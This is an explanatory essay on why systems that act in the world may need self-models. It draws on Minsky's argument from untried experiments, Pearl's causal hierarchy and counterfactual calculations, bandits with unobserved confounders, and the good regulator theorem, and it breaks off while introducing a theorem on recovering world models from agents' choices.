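# Why systems that act in the world may need internal models of themselves

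## What a model of oneself is, and why one might be needed

A self-model is a structure inside a system that the system can use to answer questions about its own body, abilities, internal processing or way of choosing. People evidently have something like this, since they can say whether they would fit through a gap in a fence or how they would take bad news. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy have long asked whether other systems that act in the world need one, and for which tasks. A well-known 1965 argument that they do starts from the observation that a system able to answer questions about things it has never tried must have something inside it that stands in for those things.

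Suppose the owner of a household robot wakes from a nap, finds the kitchen mopped and the living room vacuumed, and asks the robot three questions. "Will the floor be dry in an hour?" "Would I have kept sleeping if you had not vacuumed?" "Why did you vacuum?"

To answer the question about the floor, the robot needs an environment model, which is a model of how the world outside it changes, including how that world responds to actions. The answer depends on the amount of water, the warmth of the room and whether the windows are open, and hardly at all on the robot itself.

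The question about the nap is harder. The robot has to work out what would have happened if it had not vacuumed. A question about what would have happened had something been different is a counterfactual question, and this one is an *outcome counterfactual* because it is about what would have followed from a different action. To answer it, the robot needs to know how loud its vacuuming is, how lightly the owner sleeps, and whether anything else that afternoon, such as a delivery van, would have woken the owner anyway. Its own loudness is a fact about itself, so the answer requires a small amount of self-modeling, though the robot could treat that fact exactly as it treats the loudness of the van.

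"Why did you vacuum?" is a question about causes. If the robot answers that there were crumbs on the carpet, the owner will take this to mean that it would not have vacuumed a clean carpet, and may ask whether it would have waited had it known about the nap. These are *choice counterfactuals*, questions about what the robot would have done in a different situation. Knowledge of carpets and naps is not enough to answer them, because the answers depend on the robot's policy, which is the rule, explicit or not, that determines its action from its situation and goal. A question about what would have happened if the robot had not vacuumed can also depend on a choice counterfactual, because the answer depends on what the robot would have done instead. Emptying the dishwasher, for example, might also have woken the owner.

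Choice counterfactuals are useful for more than explanation. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) used one to define deliberate action: a machine's output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. McCarthy proposed that such a sentence is true within a theory, usually an approximate one, whose components can be changed one at a time. Suppose u depends on x, y and z, with u = 3 when all three equal 1, and u = 5 when x is 2 and the others stay at 1. Then "u is 3, but if x were 2 it would be 5" is true within the theory, because the theory lets x change alone. Two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell can settle it from a film because they share a theory of skiing in which bending the knees and weighting the downhill ski are separate components. To say whether it would have waited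 had it known about the nap, the robot needs a theory of itself in which its knowledge of the nap is a separate component.

### The argument from untried experiments

The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, had already proposed that thought works by modelling. He held that a person making a prediction translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a statement about the world. Machines such as Kelvin's tide predictor did this too. The predictor, an assembly of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like a tide, but it reproduces the height of the water at any place by adding up oscillations of various frequencies. Craik called such a device a model because its parts stand in relations similar to those in the process it imitates. A model is useful because it is cheaper or quicker than the real thing,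 as when a designer tests a small ship in a tank before the large one is built. An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of reality "and of its own possible actions" in its head could try out alternatives before committing to one. Craik does not develop the phrase about actions in that chapter, but it implies that the organism's model includes part of the organism itself.

Marvin Minsky (1965), in *Matter, Mind and Models*, took the further step. The argument runs roughly as follows.

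1. Someone describes an experiment that a creature has never carried out, and the creature answers correctly without carrying it out.
2. The experiment did not produce the answer, so something inside the creature did. It took in a coded description of the situation and gave back a coded description of the result.
3. To the extent that its responses agree with the world's, this inner mechanism is a model of the world. Minsky writes it W*.
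4. The creature is itself part of the world, and it can answer some questions about itself. W* therefore includes a model of the creature, M*.
5. Certain questions about the creature call for a description of M* as a whole. To answer those, the creature needs a model of its self-model, M**.

This section uses "model" in Minsky's sense, in which an object A* is a model of A for an observer B to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest B. In his view, leaving out the observer leads to circular definitions or to disputes about which features of A are essential. Kelvin's machine is a model of the tide for a harbour master who wants to know the depth at noon, but not for a swimmer who wants to know the temperature. The observer can also be another part of the same system, which matters for self-models. An engineer may be able to predict a robot perfectly from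 its circuit diagram, but if the robot cannot use the diagram, then the diagram is a model of the robot only for the engineer.

A person can answer "How tall am I?" using M*, his model of himself, just as a robot could use such a model to work out whether it fits under the sofa. "What kind of thing am I?" requires more than a single fact from M*. The answer, if there is one, is a description of M* that comes from M**, his model of that model. Minsky was interested in the errors this arrangement can cause. He supposed that M* has two loosely separated parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals, meanings and social life. When someone asks the person about his nature, he reports this split by saying that he has a mind as well as a body. His report is sincere and informative about how M* is organised, but it is poor evidence of how he himself is organised.

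### Where the argument is weak

The argument shows that something in the creature produces the answers, but not that this something is a separate part or that it is accurate.

On separateness Minsky was the first to have doubts. It would be convenient, he wrote, to find one region of a machine holding the knowledge and another holding only general machinery for coding questions and decoding answers, but some of the knowledge will probably go into the coding itself. With models of models the trouble grows. A higher-level model has to be able to call on W* as a program calls on a subroutine, so in one sense it contains W*, while in a more ordinary sense W* contains it. Minsky concluded that the notion "contained in" was too crude for programs, and that the intuitive notion of a model was too crude for a technical theory. (He saw no such obstacle to completeness, and held that a machine can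 contain a full description of itself.)

A sceptic could still say that the creature might have no model, only a long list of stored answers. Pearl and Mackenzie reply in *The Book of Why* that ten variables with two values each allow about 30 million causal questions, and that with more variables the answers would soon exceed any possible memory. Whatever answers the questions must therefore be a compact representation with a procedure for working out answers. This argument is good when the range of questions is wide, but it doesn't apply to a robot that can say only a dozen things about itself, all of which its manufacturer wrote in advance. It also doesn't rule out a compact representation that is spread across the whole system.

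Under Minsky's definition, a model is accurate to the extent that its answers to the questions that matter agree with those obtained from the thing itself. The owner can check the robot's forecast about the floor by waiting an hour. The robot's explanation for vacuuming, "Because there were crumbs," is much harder to check. A timer might have started the robot, and it might have produced that explanation from general knowledge of why people and machines vacuum rather than from a model of itself.

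### What it takes to have a self-model, and how much to claim

The phrase "the robot has a model" can mean that the robot stores the model explicitly, as a part one could in principle point to. McCarthy described programs of this sort, which keep sentences about the world in memory and decide what to do by inference from them. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a set of criteria for evaluating agents built on language models, lists a self-model among seven components of an agent's world model. The self-model covers the agent's capabilities, its uncertainty and the boundaries of its knowledge. The paper finds this component fragmentary in current agents, and it also suggests that developers write it out explicitly, as a registry of capabilities they can inspect.

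A model can also be implicit, meaning that the information can be recovered from the system's behaviour or internal states even though no separate part stores it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does reasonably well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an approximate model of its environment can be recovered from its policy. The procedure gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways, and infers from the option it pursues which is more likely to succeed. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained. However, it covers only models of the environment, and leaves open whether a model of the agent itself can also be recovered from the policy.

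A model may also be something that an observer attributes to a system. McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, too hot or all right, because saying so conveys real information about the machine's state. He did not ascribe to it any beliefs about its own beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) made this kind of attribution precise in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Whenever an agent keeps things within some set of acceptable states, an observer can assign a belief about the environment to each of the agent's internal states, so that the beliefs change consistently as sensor readings come in. These beliefs may be trivial, since an agent with only one internal state gets one belief that never changes. The theorem also applies to a system that regulates only its own internal condition, such as a body holding its temperature steady, but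 the observer still attributes a model of the environment, so the result does not imply that a self-regulating system has a model of itself.

Claims that agents need self-models also vary in strength. The modest claim is that a self-model helps, as McCarthy's own heating system illustrates. The upstairs of his house grew too hot because a valve stuck when a controller tried to shut off the hot water. Nothing in the system registered the failure, so a plumber had to find it. McCarthy concluded that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded and would keep track of its own state of health.

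A stronger claim is that some tasks require a self-model. McCarthy thought that programs will need beliefs about their own beliefs to reason about what they do not know and where to find it out. Minsky thought that advanced problem-solving also requires a self-model, because a machine that plans has to allocate its effort, and so must represent its own goals and resources.

The strongest claim is that every competent agent has a self-model. Its plausibility depends on what "has" means. If the model must be an explicit part of the agent, thermostats and many other systems that work well without one are evidence against the claim. If it is enough that an observer can attribute a model to the agent, the claim may be too easily satisfied to be interesting, and the theorem of Virgo and colleagues does not establish even this weaker claim for self-models. If the model can be implicit, a universal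 claim would be both substantial and open to proof, but the proof by Richens and colleagues covers only models of the environment.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The kind of question the agent has to answer also matters. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels by the information they require.

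| Level | Form | A question for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing (association) | P(y \| x): the probability of y, given that one observes x | The bedroom door is shut. Is the owner asleep? |
| Doing (intervention) | P(y \| do(x)): the probability of y if one sets x from outside | If I vacuum now, will the owner wake? |
| Imagining (counterfactual) | P(y_x \| x′, y′): the probability that y would have held under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred | I vacuumed and the owner woke. Would the owner have slept on if I had not? |

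Information from a higher level can be used to answer questions at lower levels, but not the other way around. Records of when the robot vacuumed and when the owner woke cannot by themselves show whether vacuuming wakes the owner, because the robot may have tended to vacuum on days that were noisy anyway. Experiments remove that problem, but their results are still not enough to answer questions at the level of imagining.

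Suppose the robot tosses a coin every afternoon for a year to decide whether to vacuum, and the owner wakes early on half of the vacuumed afternoons and half of the quiet ones. Perhaps vacuuming makes no difference, and the owner is restless on half of all afternoons and wakes whatever happens. Or perhaps the noise wakes the owner on half of all afternoons, when they would have slept through silence, and keeps them asleep on the other half, when they would have woken in silence. Both accounts predict the same experimental results, but they disagree about what would have happened without vacuuming on an afternoon when the robot vacuumed and the owner woke. On the first account the owner would certainly have woken anyway, and on the second they would certainly have slept on. More coin tosses cannot show which account is right, because the robot cannot both vacuum and stay quiet on the same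 afternoon.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) analyzes structural causal models, which are sets of equations that specify how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved background factors. It proves that for almost all such models (the exceptions have measure zero), data from one level of the hierarchy do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Answering those questions requires at least partial knowledge of the mechanism that produced the data. This makes Minsky's starting point somewhat more precise, because it shows that even an endless record of past events cannot replace a model for questions about what would have happened.

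The question "What if I had acted differently?" belongs to the level of imagining, and Pearl (2021) has connected reasoning of this kind with machines that hold a blueprint of themselves. The owner's questions about the nap and about why the robot vacuumed are both at that level, but answering them requires different knowledge. To answer the question about the nap, the robot sets its own action to "did not vacuum". This intervention cuts the action off from its usual causes, so the robot can apparently ignore how it came to choose. It needs that information to explain why it vacuumed.

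## Answering "what if I had acted differently?"

The owner's question, "Would I have kept sleeping if you had not vacuumed?", has a definite numerical answer if the robot has a structural causal model of the afternoon. In Pearl's definition, such a model has one equation for each observable variable, such as whether the robot vacuumed or whether the owner woke, and a probability distribution over background factors, which the robot may never observe. All the randomness in the model comes from that distribution, so the equations and the background factors on a given afternoon together determine every observable variable.

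The equations describe how values come about, which ordinary algebra does not. Pearl explained the difference with a spring in his 2012 Turing Award lecture, *The Mechanization of Causal Inference*. A weight of X = 1 kilogram stretches the spring to a length of Y = 2X, so Y is 2. The pair of equations X = 1 and Y = 2X has the same solution as the pair X = Y/2 and Y = X + 1, so both fit the observation. To find how long the spring would be with a weight of 3, one replaces the equation for X with X = 3. The first pair then gives the correct length of 6, while the second gives 4.

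### Infer, replace, recompute

Answering a counterfactual question with such a model takes three steps.

1. Infer what the background factors were, or probably were, from what in fact happened.
2. Replace the equation for the action with the alternative action.
3. Recompute the outcome, keeping the background factors from step 1.

Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate the steps with a firing squad. If a court orders an execution, a captain signals and two soldiers fire. Either shot would kill the prisoner. Given that the prisoner is dead, would he be alive if soldier A had not fired? We first infer from the death that the court gave the order and the captain signalled. We then set A's shot to "no" and leave everything before it unchanged. Soldier B still saw the signal, so B still fires and the prisoner still dies.

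In the robot's case the background factors are uncertain, so the answer is a probability. Suppose the owner wakes if the street is noisy, or if the robot vacuums while the owner is sleeping lightly. The owner sleeps lightly on 30 percent of afternoons, and the street is noisy on 10 percent. These two factors are independent of each other and, for now, of whether the robot vacuums. This afternoon the robot vacuumed and the owner woke.

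| Sleeping lightly? | Street noise? | Probability beforehand | Probability given vacuuming and waking | Without vacuuming, the owner would have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.27 | 0.73 | slept on |
| no | yes | 0.07 | 0.19 | woken |
| yes | yes | 0.03 | 0.08 | woken |
| no | no | 0.63 | 0 | slept on |

When the robot vacuums, the owner wakes in the first three rows, which have a total probability of 0.37. Step 1 rules out the fourth row and divides the other probabilities by 0.37. In steps 2 and 3, we turn the vacuum off and find the rows in which the owner would still have woken. Only street noise can wake the owner then, so the chance that they would have slept on is 1 − 0.1/0.37, or about 0.73.

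If the robot left the vacuum off for a year and counted, it would find that the owner slept through 90 percent of afternoons. That is the right answer to the question "If you don't vacuum tomorrow, will I sleep through?" The answer is different for an afternoon when the robot vacuumed and the owner woke, because the waking is evidence about that particular afternoon. Street noise is rare in general, but it was present on 27 percent of such afternoons, and leaving the vacuum off would not have helped on the noisy ones.

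The figure of 0.73 also depends on the form of the equation. Suppose that the vacuum drowns out the street, so that street noise wakes the owner only when the robot is quiet, and that the owner sleeps lightly on 37 percent of afternoons. The owner would still wake on 37 percent of vacuumed afternoons and 10 percent of quiet ones, so an experimenter would see the same results as before. But waking during the vacuuming is now no evidence of street noise, and the chance that the owner would have stayed asleep if the robot had been quiet is 0.9. Other models with the same experimental results give answers anywhere from 0.73 to 1. A robot could schedule its vacuuming perfectly without knowing which model was true. This is an instance of a general proof that competence does not determine the answers to counterfactual questions.

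### What Pearl thinks a machine needs

A robot that can do this kind of calculation can learn a lot from a complaint. In the last chapter of *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and Mackenzie imagine a robot that wakes its owner by vacuuming upstairs and is told, "You shouldn't have woken me up." The robot should conclude that vacuuming downstairs is also a bad idea while the owner sleeps, but that vacuuming is fine, even upstairs, when the owner is out or the vacuum cleaner has a silencer. It can work this out from a model in which vacuuming makes noise and noise wakes people.

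The book's other example is more demanding. A soccer coach takes a player off the field and says, "You should have passed the ball to Charlie." The coach wants the player to choose differently in similar situations, but there are far too many to list, and the coach couldn't describe most of them. So the coach points to the action and leaves the player to find the processes in his own head that produced it and give them a lower priority. Only the player can do this, because nobody else has access to those processes or even names for them.

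Pearl concludes that to benefit from thinking in this way, a machine would need at least a causal model of the world, a causal model of its own software, and a memory of how its intentions had matched events outside. A rough summary of the main components would be enough for the software model, and in Pearl's view no machine can process a full copy. In the Turing lecture he had connected this idea with Alan Turing's remark that a programmer who can trace the cause of a weakness in a learning machine can probably think of a change that would improve it. Pearl asked why a machine with a blueprint of itself should not do the tracing.

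He suggests that children acquire this memory through play. They know what they are supposed to do, do something else for fun, and learn from what happens how good their intentions are. He also conjectures that robots would play better soccer if they talked to each other as though they had free will. These are proposals for how to build a machine, and they leave open whether all three parts are necessary.

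### Intentions as evidence

A machine can also consider the question before it acts. It treats an intention it has not yet carried out as an observed fact, then works out what would happen if it did something else. Pearl's example is a former smoker tempted to light a cigarette, who should think hard about where the temptation comes from.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), use an imaginary casino to show that this can be worth money. The casino has two slot machines and has discovered that a gambler's choice between them depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The gamblers don't know this. Half of them are drunk, and the machines blink half of the time. The machines detect drunkenness with sensors and adjust their payouts accordingly.

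| Situation | Gambler is inclined to play | Wins on that machine | Wins on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | first | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | second | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk, not blinking | second | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk, blinking | first | 20% | 40% |
| Average | | 15% | 45% |

The law requires a win rate of at least 30 percent. State inspectors recruit gamblers, assign them to machines at random, and find that each machine pays out 30 percent of the time. Someone who just watches customers play finds that each machine pays out 15 percent of the time. The machines look equally good in both sets of figures, and standard bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which of several options pays best, do no better than a coin toss. Yet a gambler who always plays the machine he is *not* inclined to play wins 45 percent of the time. *An Introduction to Causal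 Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) derives this figure step by step.

The usual rule is to choose the action a that maximises E[Y | do(X = a)], the average winnings if one sets the machine to a from outside. The paper on the casino instead conditions on the intended action x, choosing the a that maximises E[Y_(X=a) | X = x]. This is what the gambler would win on average by playing a, given that he is about to play x. His intention is useful because it depends on the same hidden facts as the payout. In this casino, knowing his intention is as good as knowing those facts, since a gambler who could see the blinking and knew that he was drunk would also win at most 45 percent of the time.

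He doesn't have to know why he is inclined one way or the other. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, define an intention as the action an agent has chosen in its usual way but not yet carried out, and they allow for influences on that choice that the agent is unaware of.

The gambler can learn the missing win rates by stopping before he plays, noting which machine he is inclined to choose, and then tossing a coin to decide which to use. With two machines, he can also calculate them from other people's results. Half of all gamblers are inclined towards the first machine and win 15 percent of the time on it. The inspectors' 30 percent win rate on that machine is an average over both halves, so gamblers inclined towards the second machine would win 45 percent of the time on the first. This arithmetic is not enough with more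 than two machines, but Forney and colleagues prove that stopping and randomising works for any number. In their four-machine casino, gamblers win 20 percent of the time by following their inclination, 40 percent by playing at random, and 60 percent by playing the best machine for each inclination.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best rule that takes the intention into account is never worse than the best rule that ignores it, because a rule can always take the intention as an input and not use it. The two do equally well if nothing hidden influences both the choice and the payoff, since the intention then carries no extra information. They extend the result to sequences of decisions, where each choice also affects later situations. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, consider a wider class of actions, in which different mechanisms receive different versions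 of an input on the same occasion. They show how to discard actions that cannot be best, and they require the experimenter to state which of these actions are physically possible, since a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined even if no one can carry it out.

The rule can also be hard to apply in practice. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) adapts the casino example to medicine, with rich patients who always take a treatment and are healthier to begin with. The rule may then recommend the opposite of what a patient or doctor intends, and overruling them is often impossible or unethical. The paper instead proposes learning from whether patients follow the system's recommendation, which partly reveals the same hidden differences.

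### How much of a self-model these answers need

Step 2 of the nap calculation would have deleted any equation for the robot's own choice, so the robot seems to need no model of how it chooses.

That is nearly right, but the calculation is valid only if the robot's vacuuming is unrelated to street noise. Suppose the robot tends to vacuum when the street is loud, so that there is noise on half of the afternoons when it vacuums. Its vacuuming is then evidence of noise, and the chance that the owner would have slept on falls from 0.73 to 0.15/0.65, or 0.23. To calculate this correctly, the robot has to know how often its vacuuming and street noise occur together. It can learn this from a log of past afternoons, without knowing why it vacuums when the street is loud.

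The casino simulations support the same conclusion. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran 1,000 rounds at a time and measured regret, the number of expected wins a program loses compared with ideal play. A standard algorithm lost about 150. An algorithm that treated the inclination as one more observed feature, like the time of day, lost about 11. Their full method, which also used data from watching other gamblers, lost about 1. So nearly all the improvement came from giving the program access to its inclination, and none of it required a model of where the inclination came from.

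The rule does not require the intention to be the program's own. In an example by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, a stock-control program sees how much a shop has on its shelves and whether the manager intends to reorder. In the case they work out, it does best by always doing the opposite of what the manager intends. The mathematics is the same as for the gambler, yet nobody would say that the program has a model of itself. This casts some doubt on how much self-awareness is involved. Pearl and Mackenzie describe the ability to conceive of one's own intention and use it as evidence as a level of self-awareness that no machine known to Pearl had achieved. But the 2015 programs already used an intention as evidence, so any difficulty must lie in conceiving of it.

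A log of intentions is reliable only while the inclinations keep arising in the same way. If the gambler gave up drinking, or came to expect the reversal and began to feel drawn to the other machine, his old figures would be unreliable and he would have to collect new ones. A gambler who understood how drink and blinking lights affected him could correct the figures immediately. A model of how one chooses is therefore useful for outcome counterfactuals when the way one chooses changes, though it is not strictly necessary.

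To answer a choice counterfactual such as "Would you have waited if you had known about the nap?", the robot has to change what it knew and recompute its action. This requires the equation for its own action, which it deleted to answer the other question. Its log may not contain enough information to recover that equation. If the robot has never known about a nap in advance, the log is equally consistent with the policy "vacuum whenever there are crumbs" and the policy "vacuum whenever there are crumbs, unless someone is known to be asleep". The robot would have waited under the second policy but not under the first.

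People seem to use choice counterfactuals to learn. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a study of reports that professional pilots wrote after near misses, which contained thoughts about how things could have gone better, followed by plans. In one example, a pilot would not have begun the landing if he had understood the controller's words, and he resolves to repeat all spoken instructions back from now on. The first part is a claim about how he makes decisions. He attributes the mistake to the misheard instruction rather than to poor judgment or impatience, so his plan will help only to the extent that this diagnosis is right.

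This is the best case for the second item on Pearl's list, though it does not show that every system that learns from mistakes must have a model of its own software. The standard method of training a neural network calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. It uses an exact description of the network, so the blueprint that Pearl asks for does exist. But in Minsky's terms, that blueprint is a model for the training procedure, and the network may have no way of using it. Pearl's argument is more convincing for a machine that must improve by itself after a single sentence of advice, as the soccer player does.

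### The rule book

The objection that a machine could look up stored answers comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined someone who understands no Chinese answering questions in Chinese with the help of a rule book. In his Turing lecture, Pearl counted the entries such a book would need. A story with ten two-valued variables, such as a slightly enlarged story about rain, a sprinkler and a slippery pavement, needs about 1,000 entries for the probabilities alone. Covering all the actions multiplies that number by 1,000, and covering the counterfactuals multiplies it by 1,000 again, for a total of about a billion. (*The Book of Why* gives a figure of 30 million, but its sample question involves only observing and intervening.) A structural causal model of the same story consists of ten equations and a distribution over the background factors. Pearl held that the only way to cope with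 so many questions is to exploit the constraints of the subject, and that doing so is what we mean by understanding.

A phone could store a billion entries, so the argument depends on how quickly the number grows. By the same count, a story with thirty variables would need more than 10²⁷ entries, which no machine could store.

The counting argument is a stronger argument against a table than for a self-model. A robot's policy is already a compact way of determining what it would do in an enormous number of situations. If the robot can run its policy on a made-up situation and read off the result, it can answer many choice counterfactuals without storing a table or a separate description of the policy. The counting argument applies equally to a robot that does this and to one that consults a description of itself.

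### Pearl's verdict on learning machines

In January 2018, Pearl wrote in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions such as "What if I had acted differently?" about interventions it had not encountered before. That May, he told Quanta Magazine in *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* that deep learning's achievements amounted to "just curve fitting", and that robots without our intuitions about cause and effect could not say "I should have done better." In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), he made the milder claim that most learning machines worked purely statistically and so could not even express such questions.

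This description of machines is now out of date. In ordinary conversation, language models discuss what would have happened in untried situations, and they can say "I should have done better" whether or not they have good grounds for it. Pearl's reason for the verdict is still of interest. He argued that a system that optimises some property of its data, without reference to anything outside the data, stays at the level of seeing, however sophisticated the optimisation.

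The argument holds for a program that learns only from a table of when robots vacuumed and when owners woke. Text differs because it also contains conclusions people have drawn from experiments and from reasoning about what would have happened, such as that vacuum cleaners are noisy and that noise wakes people. A program trained on text therefore has access to people's causal models as well as to records of events. The mathematics of the hierarchy neither rules out nor guarantees that the program will learn to use those models, so whether it does is an empirical question. The 2025 tutorial by Tsirtsis and colleagues has a separate part on language models, alongside parts on cognitive science and machine learning.

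A fluent answer is not enough to show that a system is reasoning counterfactually. The firing squad is a poor test for a language model because the story and its solution have been in print for years. The sleeping owner example, with new numbers and a different setting, would be better. A system that confuses the counterfactual question with the interventional one will answer 0.9, while a system that carries out all three steps will answer 0.73. If the tester then adds that the vacuum drowns out the street, the correct answer rises to 0.9, because the owner's waking is no longer evidence of street noise. A system that has only learned to give a lower number than the obvious one will get this wrong.

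Even a perfect score would show only that the system can reason about outcomes. To find out whether it can answer choice counterfactuals about itself, a tester has to ask what it would have done in some altered situation, then put it in that situation and see what it does.

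## What competent behaviour proves about models of the environment

Questions are a good way to test a language model, but thermostats and guide dogs do their jobs well without being able to answer any. Some researchers therefore start from performance. They assume that a system succeeds at a task and try to prove that it must contain a model of whatever it is dealing with. The existing proofs cover models of the environment, but a similar proof for models of the system itself would remove the need to ask the system anything.

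### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a system S, such as the weather, and a regulator R, such as a heating and cooling unit. Together they determine an outcome Z, such as the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and they measured predictability by entropy, which is lower when the outcome is more predictable. The entropy of Z in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each. It is 0 if the same outcome always occurs and 1 for a fair coin toss.

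Suppose that cold, mild and hot days are equally common and that the unit has three settings.

| Weather | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | chilly | chilly |
| Mild | stuffy | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot | stuffy | stuffy | comfortable |

If the unit heats on cold days, stays off on mild days and cools on hot days, the room is always comfortable, so the entropy is 0. If on cold days it instead heats or stays off with equal probability, the room is chilly one time in six and comfortable otherwise, so the entropy is 0.65 bits.

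The general proof works the same way. Suppose a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same kind of weather. The outcomes would be more predictable if it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall. A regulator that minimises the entropy of outcomes therefore always produces the same outcome in the same weather. It may still choose its action at random, since on mild days the room is comfortable whether the unit is off or cooling. Conant and Ashby regarded such random choices as needless complexity and excluded them. The simplest of the best regulators then responds to each state of the system in one fixed way, so that R is a function of S.

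Conant and Ashby took this to mean that the regulator is a model of the system, because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". They concluded that model-making, once considered optional, was compulsory. They also thought they had founded a theoretical neurology, since a brain that regulates well and efficiently would have to model its surroundings.

### What the theorem leaves open, and a repair

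A fixed response can be a very poor model. In a deep cellar, the temperature may be comfortable in all weathers as long as the unit stays off, so the best regulator is a unit that never comes on. Its response is a constant function of the weather, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Richens and colleagues object to the theorem on these grounds.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth objects that a regulator which merely copies its input counts as a model under Conant and Ashby's theorem. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. The "every" in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper is also too strong, because the theorem covers only regulators without needless complexity. Virgo and colleagues, who credit earlier blog posts by Wentworth and the mathematician John Baez, point out this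 limit, which Conant and Ashby had acknowledged.

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator sees only evidence about the system, such as a weather forecast, and tries to get the best result on average. Its best action then depends on the evidence only through the probabilities that the evidence gives to the system's possible states. A best regulator without needless variation therefore acts *as if* it had worked out those probabilities and then thrown the evidence away. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, from 2025, extends the original theorem to outcomes that depend partly on chance.)

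Acting as if one had worked something out is still different from having worked it out. Wentworth's second step closes this gap by adding memory and a variety of tasks. Suppose the household robot hears its owner come home late at night, and the hour affects how likely the owner is to nap the next afternoon. After lunch someone gives the robot a job, and it doesn't know in advance which one. Some jobs are worth starting only if the chance of a nap is at most 20 percent, others only if it is at most 60 percent, and there is a job for every limit in between. If the robot's memory were the same whether the chance was 30 or 40 percent, it would make the same choice in both cases, and for a job with a limit of 35 percent one of those choices would be wrong. To choose correctly for every job, the robot must therefore have a different memory state for each probability.

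Now suppose that, to save memory, the robot stores as little as it can while still choosing perfectly. It will then not distinguish between two nights that give the same probability of a nap, so it stores exactly that probability, in some code. Wentworth proves this in general for the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each of the system's states given the evidence.

This is a model in Minsky's sense, because a later part of the process uses it to answer questions that were still open when the robot stored it. The proof depends mainly on the robot having a range of possible jobs, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator has only one. It also depends on memory being scarce, since a robot with plenty of memory could keep a full recording of the night and work out the answers later.

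Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle. According to Wikipedia, B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham first stated it in 1976. Under this principle, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances, and keeps doing so when the system it controls changes slightly, must reproduce how those disturbances develop over time. Suppose a car's cruise control only pushes the engine harder the further the speed falls short. On a long hill, the car will settle slightly below the set speed, because without a shortfall there would be no extra push. To remove the error completely, the controller needs a part that adds up past errors and holds its total once the error is zero. That part then stays constant, as the slope does. To cancel a disturbance that oscillates at a steady rate, the controller needs a part that oscillates at the same rate. Such a part is more of a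 model than a fixed response is, but it models only one feature of the road.

### Beliefs that an observer assigns

To prove a theorem that holds for every successful regulator without special assumptions, Virgo and colleagues treated the beliefs that an observer assigns to the regulator as a model.

A thermostat shows how the observer finds these beliefs. Suppose the acceptable range is 18 to 22 degrees, and the room warms by one degree each minute the heater is on and cools by one degree each minute it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 or below and off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the heater is off at 21 degrees, the room cools through 20 to 19, the heater comes on, the room warms back through 20 to 21, the heater goes off, and the cycle repeats. The thermostat and the room are therefore always in one of four combinations: off at 21, off at 20,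 on at 19 and on at 20.

The observer now says that the thermostat believes the room is at 20 or 21 degrees when the heater is off, and at 19 or 20 when it is on. These beliefs stay consistent with new evidence. When the heater is off, the belief implies that the room will next be at 19 or 20. A reading of 19 rules out 20 and turns the heater on, so the observer then assigns the belief "19 or 20". This is less precise than the evidence allows, but the definition permits forgetting. Virgo and colleagues prove that a system regulates successfully exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs like these, with the system always believing that its goal is satisfied.

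A different observer could start from the largest set of combinations that never leads outside the acceptable range. This observer would assign the thermostat the belief "19 to 22" when it is off and "18 to 21" when it is on, and neither observer would be wrong. The assigned beliefs can be trivial, as a doorstop's are. Those assigned to a detective who questions witnesses change in step with the clues and reflect something the detective really knows. Virgo and colleagues accept that their theorem covers both cases, and they leave measuring the difference to future work.

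The observer also has to know already how the room responds to the heater in order to find the combinations, so nobody could use the theorem to learn about the room by studying the thermostat.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that someone who knows none of an environment's probabilities could estimate them from the choices of a sufficiently versatile agent.

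The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current one. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a). The agent can reach any state from any other and has at least two actions. Richens and colleagues call the function P a world model because anyone who has it can simulate the environment step by step.

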